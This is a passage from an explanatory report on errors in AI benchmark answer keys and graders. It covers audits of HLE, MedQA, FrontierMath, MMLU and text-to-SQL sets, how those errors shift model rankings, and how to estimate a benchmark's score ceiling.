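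Another question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key lists oganesson. Only five atoms of this artificial element have ever been made, and it is predicted to be a solid. FutureHouse also objected that published lists of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. The fault is arguably in the question rather than the key, because the answer depends on whether a few artificial atoms count as matter on Earth and whether oganesson counts as a gas.

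FutureHouse reports its rate as 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points. By the usual formula, an interval that narrow would require about 580 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry. The 3.7 points may instead be a standard error, which would fit a sample of 150 questions. If so, the 95 percent interval would be about 22 to 36 percent.

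Phan and colleagues, who created HLE, report lower figures. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the answers in the public set. After FutureHouse published its findings, they had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18 percent.

Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent comes from how the auditors counted objections. Phan and colleagues had several experts review each question. They calculate that their rate for the same subset would rise from 18 to 25 percent if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. The remaining four points are well within the wider margin of error above.

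An invented example shows how strongly the rule can affect the result. Suppose 15 percent of questions are faulty, and each of three reviewers independently objects to 90 percent of the faulty questions and 10 percent of the sound ones:

| Rule for flagging a question | Questions flagged | Flagged questions that are actually sound |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three objects | 38.0% | 61% |
| A single reviewer objects | 22.0% | 39% |
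| At least two of three object | 17.0% | 14% |
| All three object | 11.0% | 1% |

The majority rule comes closest to the true rate in this example, but it works less well on specialized questions. If only one of the three reviewers knows the relevant research, the other two can outvote a correct objection. Accepting a single objection would prevent this, but would also flag sound questions whenever one reviewer was mistaken.

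The two audits also used somewhat different criteria. A conflict with published research is good evidence against an answer, but it does not prove the answer wrong, especially since HLE accepted questions based on unpublished work. Experts may also agree with an answer without knowing that a paper contradicts it. Both rates therefore measure how many answers are disputed, and the share that is actually wrong could be higher or lower.

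### HLE-Verified and HLE-Diamond

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried to repair HLE in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists checked the question, answer and explanation of each of the benchmark's 2,500 items. Several models also tried each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted an item only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound.

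If an item seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose between them or combined them. The corrections had to preserve what the question was meant to test. The results were:

| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The 73 percent figure for HLE includes questions whose answers were not shown to be faulty. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. The uncertain group contains questions the team could not settle, often because they required specialized knowledge or unstated assumptions. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where answers are easier to verify.

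The kind of problem varied by subject. Among items that failed the first check, the listed answer was wrong in 36.8 percent of those in mathematics and 38.2 percent of those in biology and medicine. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers usually could not tell whether the listed answer was right.

One corrected answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100 percent of the time, because different calculation routines on the same hardware can produce slightly different numbers. The auditors changed this to exactly 100 percent, the theoretical value. An engineer might observe the original answer in practice, so the problem may have been that the question didn't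 specify theory or practice.

Other corrections were less debatable. In a mathematics item, checking small cases showed that the listed formula was wrong. In a medical item about complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, the key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage.

Zhai and colleagues then compared leading models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Overall accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. On items whose question or answer had been faulty, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33.4 to 43.3 percent overall and from 14.4 to 52.5 percent on the repaired items.

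These gains can be used to estimate what share of the benchmark's questions were repaired in a way that could affect scores. If only those questions changed a model's score, the share is the overall gain divided by the gain on the repaired questions. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26 percent. The estimate is also about 26 percent for four of the other six models in the published table, and 24 and 29 percent for the remaining two.

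The repaired questions were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 answered 52.5 percent of them correctly, compared with about 40 percent of the other questions. This would be expected from HLE's selection process, since an easy question could pass the model filter if its key was wrong. But the auditors also used models to find errors and suggest repairs, which may have made the new keys more likely to match models' answers.

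HLE's makers have since issued a smaller, refined version called HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm now uses this version in its overall index of model performance. Removing doubtful questions should raise the ceiling, but measuring by how much would require a fresh audit of a random sample from the 1,000.

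### Physicians re-check MedQA

The counting rule also affects the result for medical questions. MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had US physicians re-check its test questions for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, the paper that introduced Google's Med-Gemini models.

The physicians unanimously judged 7.4 percent of the questions unfit for evaluating a model. About half of these (3.8 percent of the test) lacked necessary information, such as a figure the question referred to. Another 2.9 percent of the test had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7 percent was ambiguous. When only a majority had to agree, the share of questions excluded rose to as much as 20.9 percent.

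The unanimous figure is a cautious estimate of clear faults. The majority figure also includes many questions on which physicians disagreed, some of which may be sound but difficult. Readers could form very different impressions of MedQA depending on which figure they saw.

### FrontierMath: errors in problems written by mathematicians

Experts wrote and vetted every question in FrontierMath, but many errors remained. The benchmark, run by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, contains original mathematics problems. Most would take a specialist several hours to solve, and some would take days.

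In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but had not finished checking them by hand. The corrected version came out on June 12, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports errors in 42 percent of the problems.

The published counts show how the errors were divided between the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the exceptionally difficult problems in Tier 4:

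| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Total affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38.0% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42.0% |

The hardest problems were affected about as often as the others, but Epoch AI removed 14 percent of them, compared with less than 2 percent of the main set. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, although seven removals are too few to be sure.

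Longer solutions are more likely to contain errors. If a solution has 20 steps and the writer gets each one right 98 percent of the time, the whole solution is correct only 67 percent of the time. Another mathematician can catch some of the mistakes, but a full check may take as long as solving the problem. If a FrontierMath key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong, because a program compares the submitted answer, often a whole number, with the listed one.

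The 42 percent figure counts problems with errors that Epoch AI addressed, and some corrections may not have changed the final answer. For example, an unclear condition might need fixing even if most readers would still reach the intended result. Still, the rate is strong evidence against assuming that an answer key is sound because specialists wrote it.

### Which rates can be compared

The audits used different definitions of a fault, so their results do not form a simple ranking of benchmarks:

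| Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | Any error in the question, options or key | 6.5% |
| MMLU, virology | The same | 57% |
| MedQA | Physicians unanimously find the question unfit | 7.4% |
| MedQA | Most physicians find it unfit | Up to 20.9% |
| GPQA, full set | An expert's answer differs from the key | 35% |
| GPQA, full set | The same, without admitted mistakes | 26% |
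| HLE, all subjects | Experts disagree with the key | 15.4% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | The same, with several reviewers | About 18% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| HLE, text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the key | 29% |
| HLE, text-only | Auditors changed the question or key | About 26% (inferred) |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI corrected or removed the problem | 42% |

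Some of these rates differ only because they were calculated differently. The two MedQA rates are based on the same questions and the same physicians' verdicts, and the 18 and 25 percent rates for HLE's health-related subset also share one set of questions and verdicts. Excluding the mistakes that experts admitted lowers GPQA's rate from 35 to 26 percent.

The differences between MMLU's subjects are more likely to be real, because the auditors used the same procedure for every subject. Virology's 57 percent error rate is far above the benchmark's average, and neither sampling error nor disagreement between annotators can explain the gap. It probably comes from the sources of the questions and the way they were copied.

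The makers' figure of 15.4 percent for all of HLE and the 26 percent implied by HLE-Verified probably differ partly because the two reviews counted different things. HLE-Verified's revisions include corrections to notation and formatting, and problems of this kind made up almost 95 percent of the faults in the wording of computer science questions. An expert who understood the question despite such a fault might still have agreed with the answer key. The later audit may also have found errors that the makers' reviewers missed.

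FrontierMath's error rate is more than six times MMLU's, although both audits counted errors in questions as well as wrong answers. Closer checking could explain some of the gap, since Epoch AI used AI to search for errors, while MMLU's annotators each had hundreds of questions to review. The problems also differ in how easily they can be checked. An annotator can check many MMLU answers in a textbook, but an original FrontierMath problem has no published answer and may take hours to solve.

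## What correcting the errors does to scores and rankings

Correcting a benchmark usually raises scores. Leading models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on HLE-Verified. Someone choosing between two systems cares more about whether their order changes, which depends on how evenly the errors affected their scores.

### Why the order often survives

Suppose a grader treats every system alike, with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. By the formula given earlier, a system's expected score is

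score = 0.10 + 0.85 × true accuracy

The expected score rises linearly with true accuracy, so the better system always has the higher expected score. Two systems with true accuracies of 84 and 80 percent have expected scores of 81.4 and 78.0 percent, which shrinks the lead from 4 points to 3.4.

A smaller lead takes more questions to detect. If the two systems make mistakes independently, a 4-point lead needs about 710 questions to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level with perfect grading, and about 1,070 with this grader.

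Wrong keys have a similar effect if no system matches them. If 6 percent of keys are wrong, a 4-point lead on the other questions shrinks to 3.76 points overall. The stable rankings at TREC-8 fit this pattern, since a strict assessor was strict with every system.

### How errors can reverse the order

The order can change when the grader accepts correct answers in one system's style more often than in another's. Suppose it accepts 93 percent of the correct answers from the system that is 84 percent accurate and 99 percent of those from the one that is 80 percent accurate, perhaps because the weaker system writes shorter answers. With the same specificity as before, the better system scores 79.7 percent and the weaker one 81.2 percent. Exact match reordered systems this way by penalizing those that answered in full sentences.

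A system can also gain an advantage by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key. Let e be the share of wrong keys and d the better system's lead on the soundly keyed questions. If the better system matches none of the wrong keys and the weaker one matches a share r of them, the weaker system comes out ahead when

e × r > (1 − e) × d

If 6 percent of the answer keys are wrong and the stronger system leads by 2 points, the weaker system has to match more than 31 percent of the wrong keys to overtake it. If 40 percent of the keys are wrong, matching 3 percent of them is enough. Rankings are therefore easiest to reverse when the scores are close and many of the keys are wrong.

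### Medical questions: almost the same order

For *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared twelve language models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks. They then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check 612 of the answer keys. It did not see the tested models' answers. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the published key, examined every objection. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key:

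| Group of questions | Checked | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models were wrong | 107 | 65 |
| All twelve models were right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

The audit classed only 22 of the 125 flagged keys as plainly wrong, and most of the others as ambiguous or as having an equally good alternative. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage daily activities, is adequate by itself for judging outcomes after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no".

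Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same except that DeepSeek V4 Flash, previously tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 86.83 percent, moved ahead with 89.87 percent to Pro's 89.56 percent.

Every model had missed 65 of the 125 removed questions, so removing those could not have affected the order. It would, on its own, raise a score of 86.8 percent by about 1.9 points. Removing the other 60 broke the tie. The published scores imply that V4 Pro had received credit for 28 of them and V4 Flash for 19.

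The result is good evidence that these particular faults did not distort the ranking, but the test was not a demanding one. The models' scores ranged from 65 to 88 percent, so most were too far apart for 60 questions to reorder them. The audit also left out 1,076 questions that some models had missed but on which the four leaders agreed. Faults in those questions could affect the order of the weaker models.

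Removing a question with a wrong key also changes scores less than correcting the key. Removal takes a point away from systems that matched the wrong key, but gives none to systems that had the right answer.

Using a model as the reviewer adds another uncertainty. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models had chosen the same option, which differed from the key. The flag stood for 59 of these questions, and in 45 cases the reviewer chose the same answer as those models. The models may all have been right, or the reviewer may have shared their misconception. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

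Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite an earlier and more general warning, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt and colleagues, 2021). They report that it examined ten widely used machine-learning test sets and found that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average. One set was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With corrected labels, the image classifier VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 if originally mislabeled images became 5 percent more common in the test set. This change was hypothetical, so it shows how fragile a close ranking can be, not that the published ranking was wrong.

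### Database questions: a very different order

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a system answers a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The answer key is also a query. The grader runs both and accepts the system's query if the results match.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8 percent of 498 questions from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, and in 62.8 percent of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI tool suggested possible errors, and people with SQL expertise made the final decisions. One BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the query in the answer key also counts kindergarten.

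To see how such errors affect rankings, they took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, the public part of the benchmark. They corrected 48 of them and ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. Twelve agents improved and four got worse. These are some of the largest changes:

| Agent | Rank before | Rank after | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | +31% |
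| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | +27% |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | +29% |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | +3% |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 | Decline |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | Decline |

CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent. SFT CodeS-15B had the largest relative decline, 7 percent, falling from 56 to 52 percent. GSR improved slightly but lost nine places because other agents improved much more.

The SQL keyword DISTINCT explains part of the difference between CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B. It tells the database to count repeated entries only once, and the annotators had left it out of several answer keys that needed it. CHESS included it and lost credit on five questions. On two of those questions, SFT CodeS-15B left it out, as the annotators had, and gained credit. Correcting those two keys gave CHESS credit for two more questions and SFT CodeS-15B credit for two fewer, which changed the gap between them by four questions.

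Jin and colleagues compared the systems' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions. The sample therefore represented the uncorrected benchmark fairly well, and the corrections changed the order far more than the sampling had.

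The size of the effect is much less certain. With only 16 agents, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. Some scores also changed for reasons other than the corrections. CHESS gained 26 of the corrected questions and lost four, but its total rose by only 19, so it must have lost a net three among the uncorrected questions, perhaps because its output varies from run to run.

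Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 questions and revised the background information supplied with 17, which changed what some questions asked. An agent may have misunderstood the original version, so a higher score after the corrections does not always mean that the old key had wrongly rejected a good answer. Correcting only the key queries produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after all the corrections.

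Even with these reservations, the contrast with the medical study is unsurprising. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 4 percent of their questions, and every model had missed about half of those. Jin and colleagues changed 48 percent of theirs, including 41 key queries, and some agents had benefited from the original mistakes.

### How large a lead has to be

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, estimated how much of a lead on BIRD's leaderboard could be due to faulty questions. Their auditing program, SALUS, has four language models write a query for each question. It compares the results and structure of their queries with the answer key, and learns which model to rely on for each kind of query. On 298 questions with hand-checked labels, it flagged 93 percent of the faulty ones and 11 percent of the sound ones.

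SALUS flagged 37.2 percent of the development set. After a Rogan-Gladen correction for the program's own mistakes, the estimated error rate is about 37 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 43 percent. For Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, the correction lowers the figure from 31.4 to about 27 percent. BIRD's makers had already reviewed their data in November 2025, but the review left in place 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand in a random sample of 200.

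Correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, as in the DISTINCT example. Zhou and colleagues assume that each correction is equally likely to favor either system and is independent of the others. The standard deviation of the total change is then at most

2 × √(faulty questions) / (all questions)

With 564 faulty questions out of 1,534, this is 3.1 points. A system would need a lead of 5.09 points for 95 percent confidence that it would stay ahead after the corrections. By this standard, the top system on the development set is not reliably ahead of any of the next 20.

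The threshold is too high if errors are mostly random, because many corrections affect two systems in the same way. If each correction changed the gap between them by one question half the time and otherwise left it unchanged, the threshold would be only 1.8 points.

But the threshold could also be too low, because it rests on the assumption that errors favor no system on average. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, CHESS's lead over SFT CodeS-15B grew from 6 to 29 points. These two systems were the most extreme pair in a sample of 100 questions, so the change would probably be smaller on the full set. But any systematic part of the change would remain however many questions the benchmark had, and a 5-point lead might not be enough.

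BIRD also has hidden test questions, and the Kendall correlation between the development and test rankings of the top 30 systems was 0.664. Zhou and colleagues calculate that it should be only about 0.41 if the test keys were clean and the development scores were as noisy as they assume. They suggest that both sets may contain similar errors, which would favor the same systems in both rankings, but they acknowledge that their model may overstate the noise. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is correct, so agreement between two parts of one benchmark is weak evidence that its ranking is right.

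### Hardt's case for noisy labels

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that benchmarks can rank systems well even when many labels are wrong. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he still considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

Part of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large set of labeled images that drove much of the progress in computer vision. Hardt's group built a deliberately different set of the same size, ImageNot, by choosing web images according to their captions, and nobody checked the labels carefully. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular model designs ranked in exactly the same order on both sets. Accuracy figures do not carry over as rankings do, and *The Emerging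 Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the same institute, concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The experiment is strong evidence that careless labeling doesn't always ruin a ranking. But the researchers trained each design from scratch on each set, so they compared methods of building a classifier rather than finished systems. There is also no obvious reason why caption errors would favor one design, whereas the missing DISTINCT keywords favored agents that also left them out.

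### One label each or several?

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) develop the mathematical side of Hardt's argument. They consider how to spend a fixed budget of labels to find the better of two systems. They prove that, for yes-or-no questions and a large enough budget, labeling more questions once is better than labeling fewer questions several times and taking the majority label.

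For example, suppose two systems have true accuracies of 84 and 80 percent, each annotator is right 80 percent of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. A budget of 1,500 labels gives these approximate results:

| | One label per question | Three labels per question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,500 | 500 |
| Correct keys | 80% | 89.6% |
| Expected lead of the better system | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
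| Standard error of the lead | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Chance that the better system scores higher | 95% | 90% |

Voting makes the expected lead larger, but using fewer questions makes the measured lead noisier. If q is the accuracy of one annotator, a majority vote of three multiplies the expected lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Tripling the number of questions instead divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, so it always helps more than voting.

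This comparison gives the intuition, but the full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a large random deviation falls as a sample grows. Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets, and one label per question was consistently best.

They leave questions with more than two possible answers as an open problem. A simple case suggests that the advice often holds there too. If a wrong key matches neither system's answer, both systems lose the point and the question stops being informative. With labels that are 80 percent accurate, 1,500 questions would leave about 1,200 informative ones, while 500 questions would leave at most 500, however accurate their labels.

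### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem requires the answer key to be at least as accurate on questions that only the better system gets right as on questions that only the weaker system gets right. BIRD's DISTINCT errors go against this condition, because the key was wrong on questions that CHESS got right and SFT CodeS-15B got wrong.

An answer key can reverse the ranking of two systems if it is wrong more often on the questions that only the better system answers correctly. Suppose only the better system is right on 17 percent of yes-or-no questions, and only the weaker one is right on 13 percent. If the key is right on 70 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second, the weaker system is expected to score 3.6 points higher. Adding questions then makes the wrong ranking more likely. Majority voting can correct the ranking, but in this example it takes nine labels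 per question.

Even nine labels would not help if most annotators shared the same misconception. Dorner and Hardt rule this case out by assuming that every label is more likely to be right than wrong. That assumption is doubtful for BIRD, because Jin and colleagues attribute 58 percent of its faulty questions at least partly to a limited understanding of the database, and a second annotator with the same documentation could easily make the same mistake.

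Another condition is that voting must not improve the answer key mainly on questions that favor the better system. If it did, extra labels could be more useful than extra questions. This condition is harder to check, because you would need to know which system is better and how accurate the labels are on different questions.

The theorem also assumes that writing new questions takes no time, which is unrealistic for expert benchmarks. By the rough estimates given earlier, a GPQA question takes 30 minutes to write and 15 minutes for each expert to check. Two extra answers would therefore double the time spent on a question rather than triple it. In the yes-or-no model, one answer per question is still better if each answer is right more than about 71 percent of the time. If writing a question takes an hour, that threshold rises to about 87 percent.

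Dorner and Hardt recommend that benchmark makers first collect several labels per item for a small sample, to find ambiguous instructions and choose suitable annotators. They can then label each item in the full set once. This would probably have caught some of the misunderstandings in BIRD before they spread through the benchmark, if someone who knew the databases had reviewed the sample.

Their advice applies to rankings. They make an exception for projects that need a precise measure of a system's accuracy, because labeling each question only once can leave many answer keys wrong. In the example with 1,500 questions, a system that answered everything correctly would have an expected score of only 80 percent.

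## How to estimate the highest attainable score

A team can estimate a benchmark's highest attainable score by having experts answer a random sample of its questions and checking the grader separately. The estimate is a range because the sample is limited and some faults only sometimes cause a correct system to lose a point.

### Auditing a random sample

1. Draw questions at random from the whole benchmark. Three hundred are enough for a rough estimate. If the benchmark is as small as GPQA's diamond set, which has 198 questions, check all of them.
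2. Have two experts in the subject answer each question separately before they see the key. They may use reference works, but they should mark any guesses and report any question that has no single defensible answer.
3. Send a question to a third expert if either answer differs from the key or either expert reports a problem. The third expert sees all the answers in random order, without knowing which one is the key's, and decides which are correct.
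4. Record each fault as a key error, an incomplete key, a flawed question or a grader mistake. Leave grader mistakes out of the fault rate, because the next step measures them. If the three experts cannot settle a question, treat it as flawed.
5. Measure the grader on a separate set of correct answers from the kinds of system that the benchmark will test. People must confirm that these answers are correct without seeing the grader's verdicts.
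6. Combine the fault rate with the grader's sensitivity.

If each expert needs 15 minutes per question, the estimate given earlier for GPQA, two experts will spend a total of 150 hours on 300 questions. At $100 an hour, that costs $15,000, plus the third expert's time.

The procedure misses a wrong key when both experts independently give the same wrong answer. The third expert can look for these errors by checking some of the undisputed questions against sources. Finding no errors in 100 such questions is only mildly reassuring, since that result is compatible with an error rate of nearly 4 percent.

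An estimate also applies to only one version of a benchmark. Ye (2025) warns in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that benchmarks built with the help of language models need active maintenance, or they can spread systematic errors into evaluation and later training.

### A worked example

Suppose the experts find 18 key errors in 300 questions and no other faults. The estimated error rate, p, is 6 percent. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

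(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The error rate is then between 3.8 and 9.3 percent, so with a perfect grader the ceiling is between 90.7 and 96.2 percent. If a sample of 1,000 questions had the same error rate, the range for the ceiling would narrow to between 92.4 and 95.3 percent.

Now suppose the experts also find 12 questions that are flawed or have an incomplete key. A correct system might give the listed answer to all 12, which leaves the ceiling unchanged, or to none, which raises the total loss to 30 points out of 300 and puts the ceiling between 86.1 and 92.9 percent. The full range is therefore 86.1 to 96.2 percent.

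Grader errors lower the ceiling further. Suppose the grader accepts 194 of 200 correct answers. Its estimated sensitivity is then 97 percent, with an interval from 93.6 to 98.6 percent. If the system gets the 12 doubtful questions right, the best estimate of the ceiling is 0.94 × 0.97, or 91.2 percent.

Multiplying the two lower limits would give 84.9 percent, which is too pessimistic because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. A better method combines the distances between the estimates and their lower limits, which are 3.3 points for the questions and 3.4 points for the grader:

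√((0.97 × 3.3)² + (0.94 × 3.4)²) = 4.5 points

The lower limit is then 86.7 percent. The same method gives the upper limit and the results for a system that loses the doubtful questions:

| Result on the 12 doubtful questions | Perfect grader | Grader with 97% measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Wins all of them | 90.7–96.2% | 86.7–93.8% |
| Loses all of them | 86.1–92.9% | 82.4–90.5% |

These figures exclude the points a correct system gains when the grader accepts its answer despite a wrong key. If the grader's specificity is 95 percent, this would add only about 0.3 points.

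A larger sample would narrow each range in the table, but the doubtful questions would still make a difference of about 4 points. Reducing that difference requires an assumption about how a correct system behaves. If all 12 were flawed four-option questions and the system guessed, it would be marked wrong on nine of them on average, and its expected score with a perfect grader would be 91 percent.

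### Why auditing only missed questions gives a biased rate

Auditors often start with the questions that models miss, because faults are common there. This is an efficient way to find faults, but the resulting rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, in which a model checked the answer keys, shows how large the difference can be:

| Group | Questions | Checked | Flagged |
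|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 445 | 60 |
| Some models wrong, but the four leaders agree | 1,076 | 0 | Unknown |
| All twelve models right | 1,448 | 60 | 0 |

Auditing only the first group would give an estimate of 61 percent doubtful keys, and pooling all 612 checks would give 20 percent. Both figures are too high for the whole benchmark because the audit checked a much larger share of the suspicious questions than of the rest.

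Weighting fixes this by counting each group according to its size:

overall rate = sum over groups of (questions in group × fault rate in group) / all questions

Almost all the uncertainty in the overall fault rate comes from the questions that seemed least suspicious. If the unchecked group has no faults, the overall rate is 125 / 3,076, or 4.1 percent. If it has the same fault rate as the questions on which the leaders disagree, the overall rate is 8.8 percent. If the last group also has a fault rate of 6 percent, the highest rate compatible with finding no faults in 60 questions, the overall rate rises to 11.6 percent.

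The best allocation of a fixed number of checks gives each group a share proportional to its size × √(r(1 − r)), where r is its expected fault rate. If the fault rates were 5 percent in the unchecked group and 2 percent among the questions that every model got right, about 50 of 612 checks should go to the questions that every model missed and about 417 to the two groups that the audit barely covered.

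*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) shows why cases where all models agree also need checking. Four AI systems searched companies' annual reports for debt covenants that set a financial threshold. Other language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read a sample of the reports in full. They confirmed a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four systems had found one, but they also found one in 16 of the 220 reports where all four had found none.

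The study estimates that about 5 percent of the reports in which none of the four systems found a threshold do state one. These missed reports make up about one in eight of all reports that state a threshold, so none of the systems could have found more than about 88 percent of the total. The estimate depends heavily on how a threshold is defined, and a narrower definition lowers the 5 percent to about 1 percent.

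### When every model contradicts the key

An answer key is worth checking when several strong models agree on a different answer. In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this approach on 5,406 MMLU questions, using four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

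All twelve models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the key gave a different one. Yue and Vance resolved 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and in the other experts chose a third option.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer in the key is that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what the import subtracts from net exports.

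The method was very precise but missed most of the known errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and all twelve models contradicted the original key on only 34 of them, or 40 percent. If the method also catches 40 percent of the errors that nobody has found yet, the 63 confirmed errors imply a total of

63 / 0.40 = about 158 wrong keys, or 2.9 percent of the questions

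Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The two searches together found 85 + 63 − 34 = 114 wrong keys out of an estimated total of about 158, so about 44 would remain undiscovered. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total could be between roughly 130 and 185, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of all keys.

The main assumption is that the 85 known errors are typical of all the errors. They may not be, because both experts and models notice obvious errors more easily. If the undiscovered errors are subtler than the known ones, the method catches fewer than 40 percent of them and the true total is higher than 158.

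The estimate also assumes that the keys in the six unresolved cases are right. If all six are wrong, the total rises to about 173, or 3.2 percent. The estimate further assumes that the confirmed errors are real, but knowing that twelve models had contradicted the key may have influenced the reviewers of the newly disputed questions.

The 2.9 percent figure is consistent with the 6.5 percent reported earlier for MMLU, because the higher figure also includes unclear questions and options. The two samples may also represent MMLU's subjects in different proportions.

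Requiring all twelve models to agree is a demanding test. If each model independently gave the right answer to 92.6 percent of the questions with wrong answer keys, all twelve would do so on only 40 percent of them. Requiring just ten to agree would catch about 95 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same questions, and the looser rule would also flag more correct keys.

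Memorization can also hide errors. Gema and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the listed answer even when it was wrong, and suggested that the models may have seen the questions and answers during training. If even one of the twelve models has memorized a wrong listed answer, the twelve will not all agree on a different one.

### How often models share a wrong answer

The precision of this method depends on how often models make the same mistake on questions with correct keys. Suppose 6 percent of keys are wrong and the models unanimously contradict 40 percent of those. If they also unanimously contradict 0.5 percent of the correct keys, 84 percent of the flagged keys are wrong. If weaker models or harder questions raise that 0.5 percent to 5 percent, only 34 percent of the flagged keys are wrong.

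Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for this problem in MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9 percent), three models gave the same answer and it differed from the key's, counting only responses from which a program could extract an answer. When two of the models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent expected if their errors were independent.

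Some of this agreement must come from questions with wrong answer keys, since models that answer those questions correctly will also agree. But the MMStar study did not include human review of the 134 questions, so it cannot separate those cases from shared mistakes. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the questions candidates for human review.

This kind of audit needs checking too. An early version of the audit software sometimes replaced a model's answer with the one in the answer key, and fixing that error multiplied the number of unanimous objections by eleven.

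Language models also seem to share mistakes on medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers from language models matched on 59 percent of MedQA's questions. According to the key, 13.4 percent of these unanimous answers were wrong, which is 7.9 percent of the whole test. The physicians who re-checked MedQA unanimously found a wrong key in only 2.9 percent of questions, so the models were probably mistaken on many of the questions where their shared answer differed from the key.

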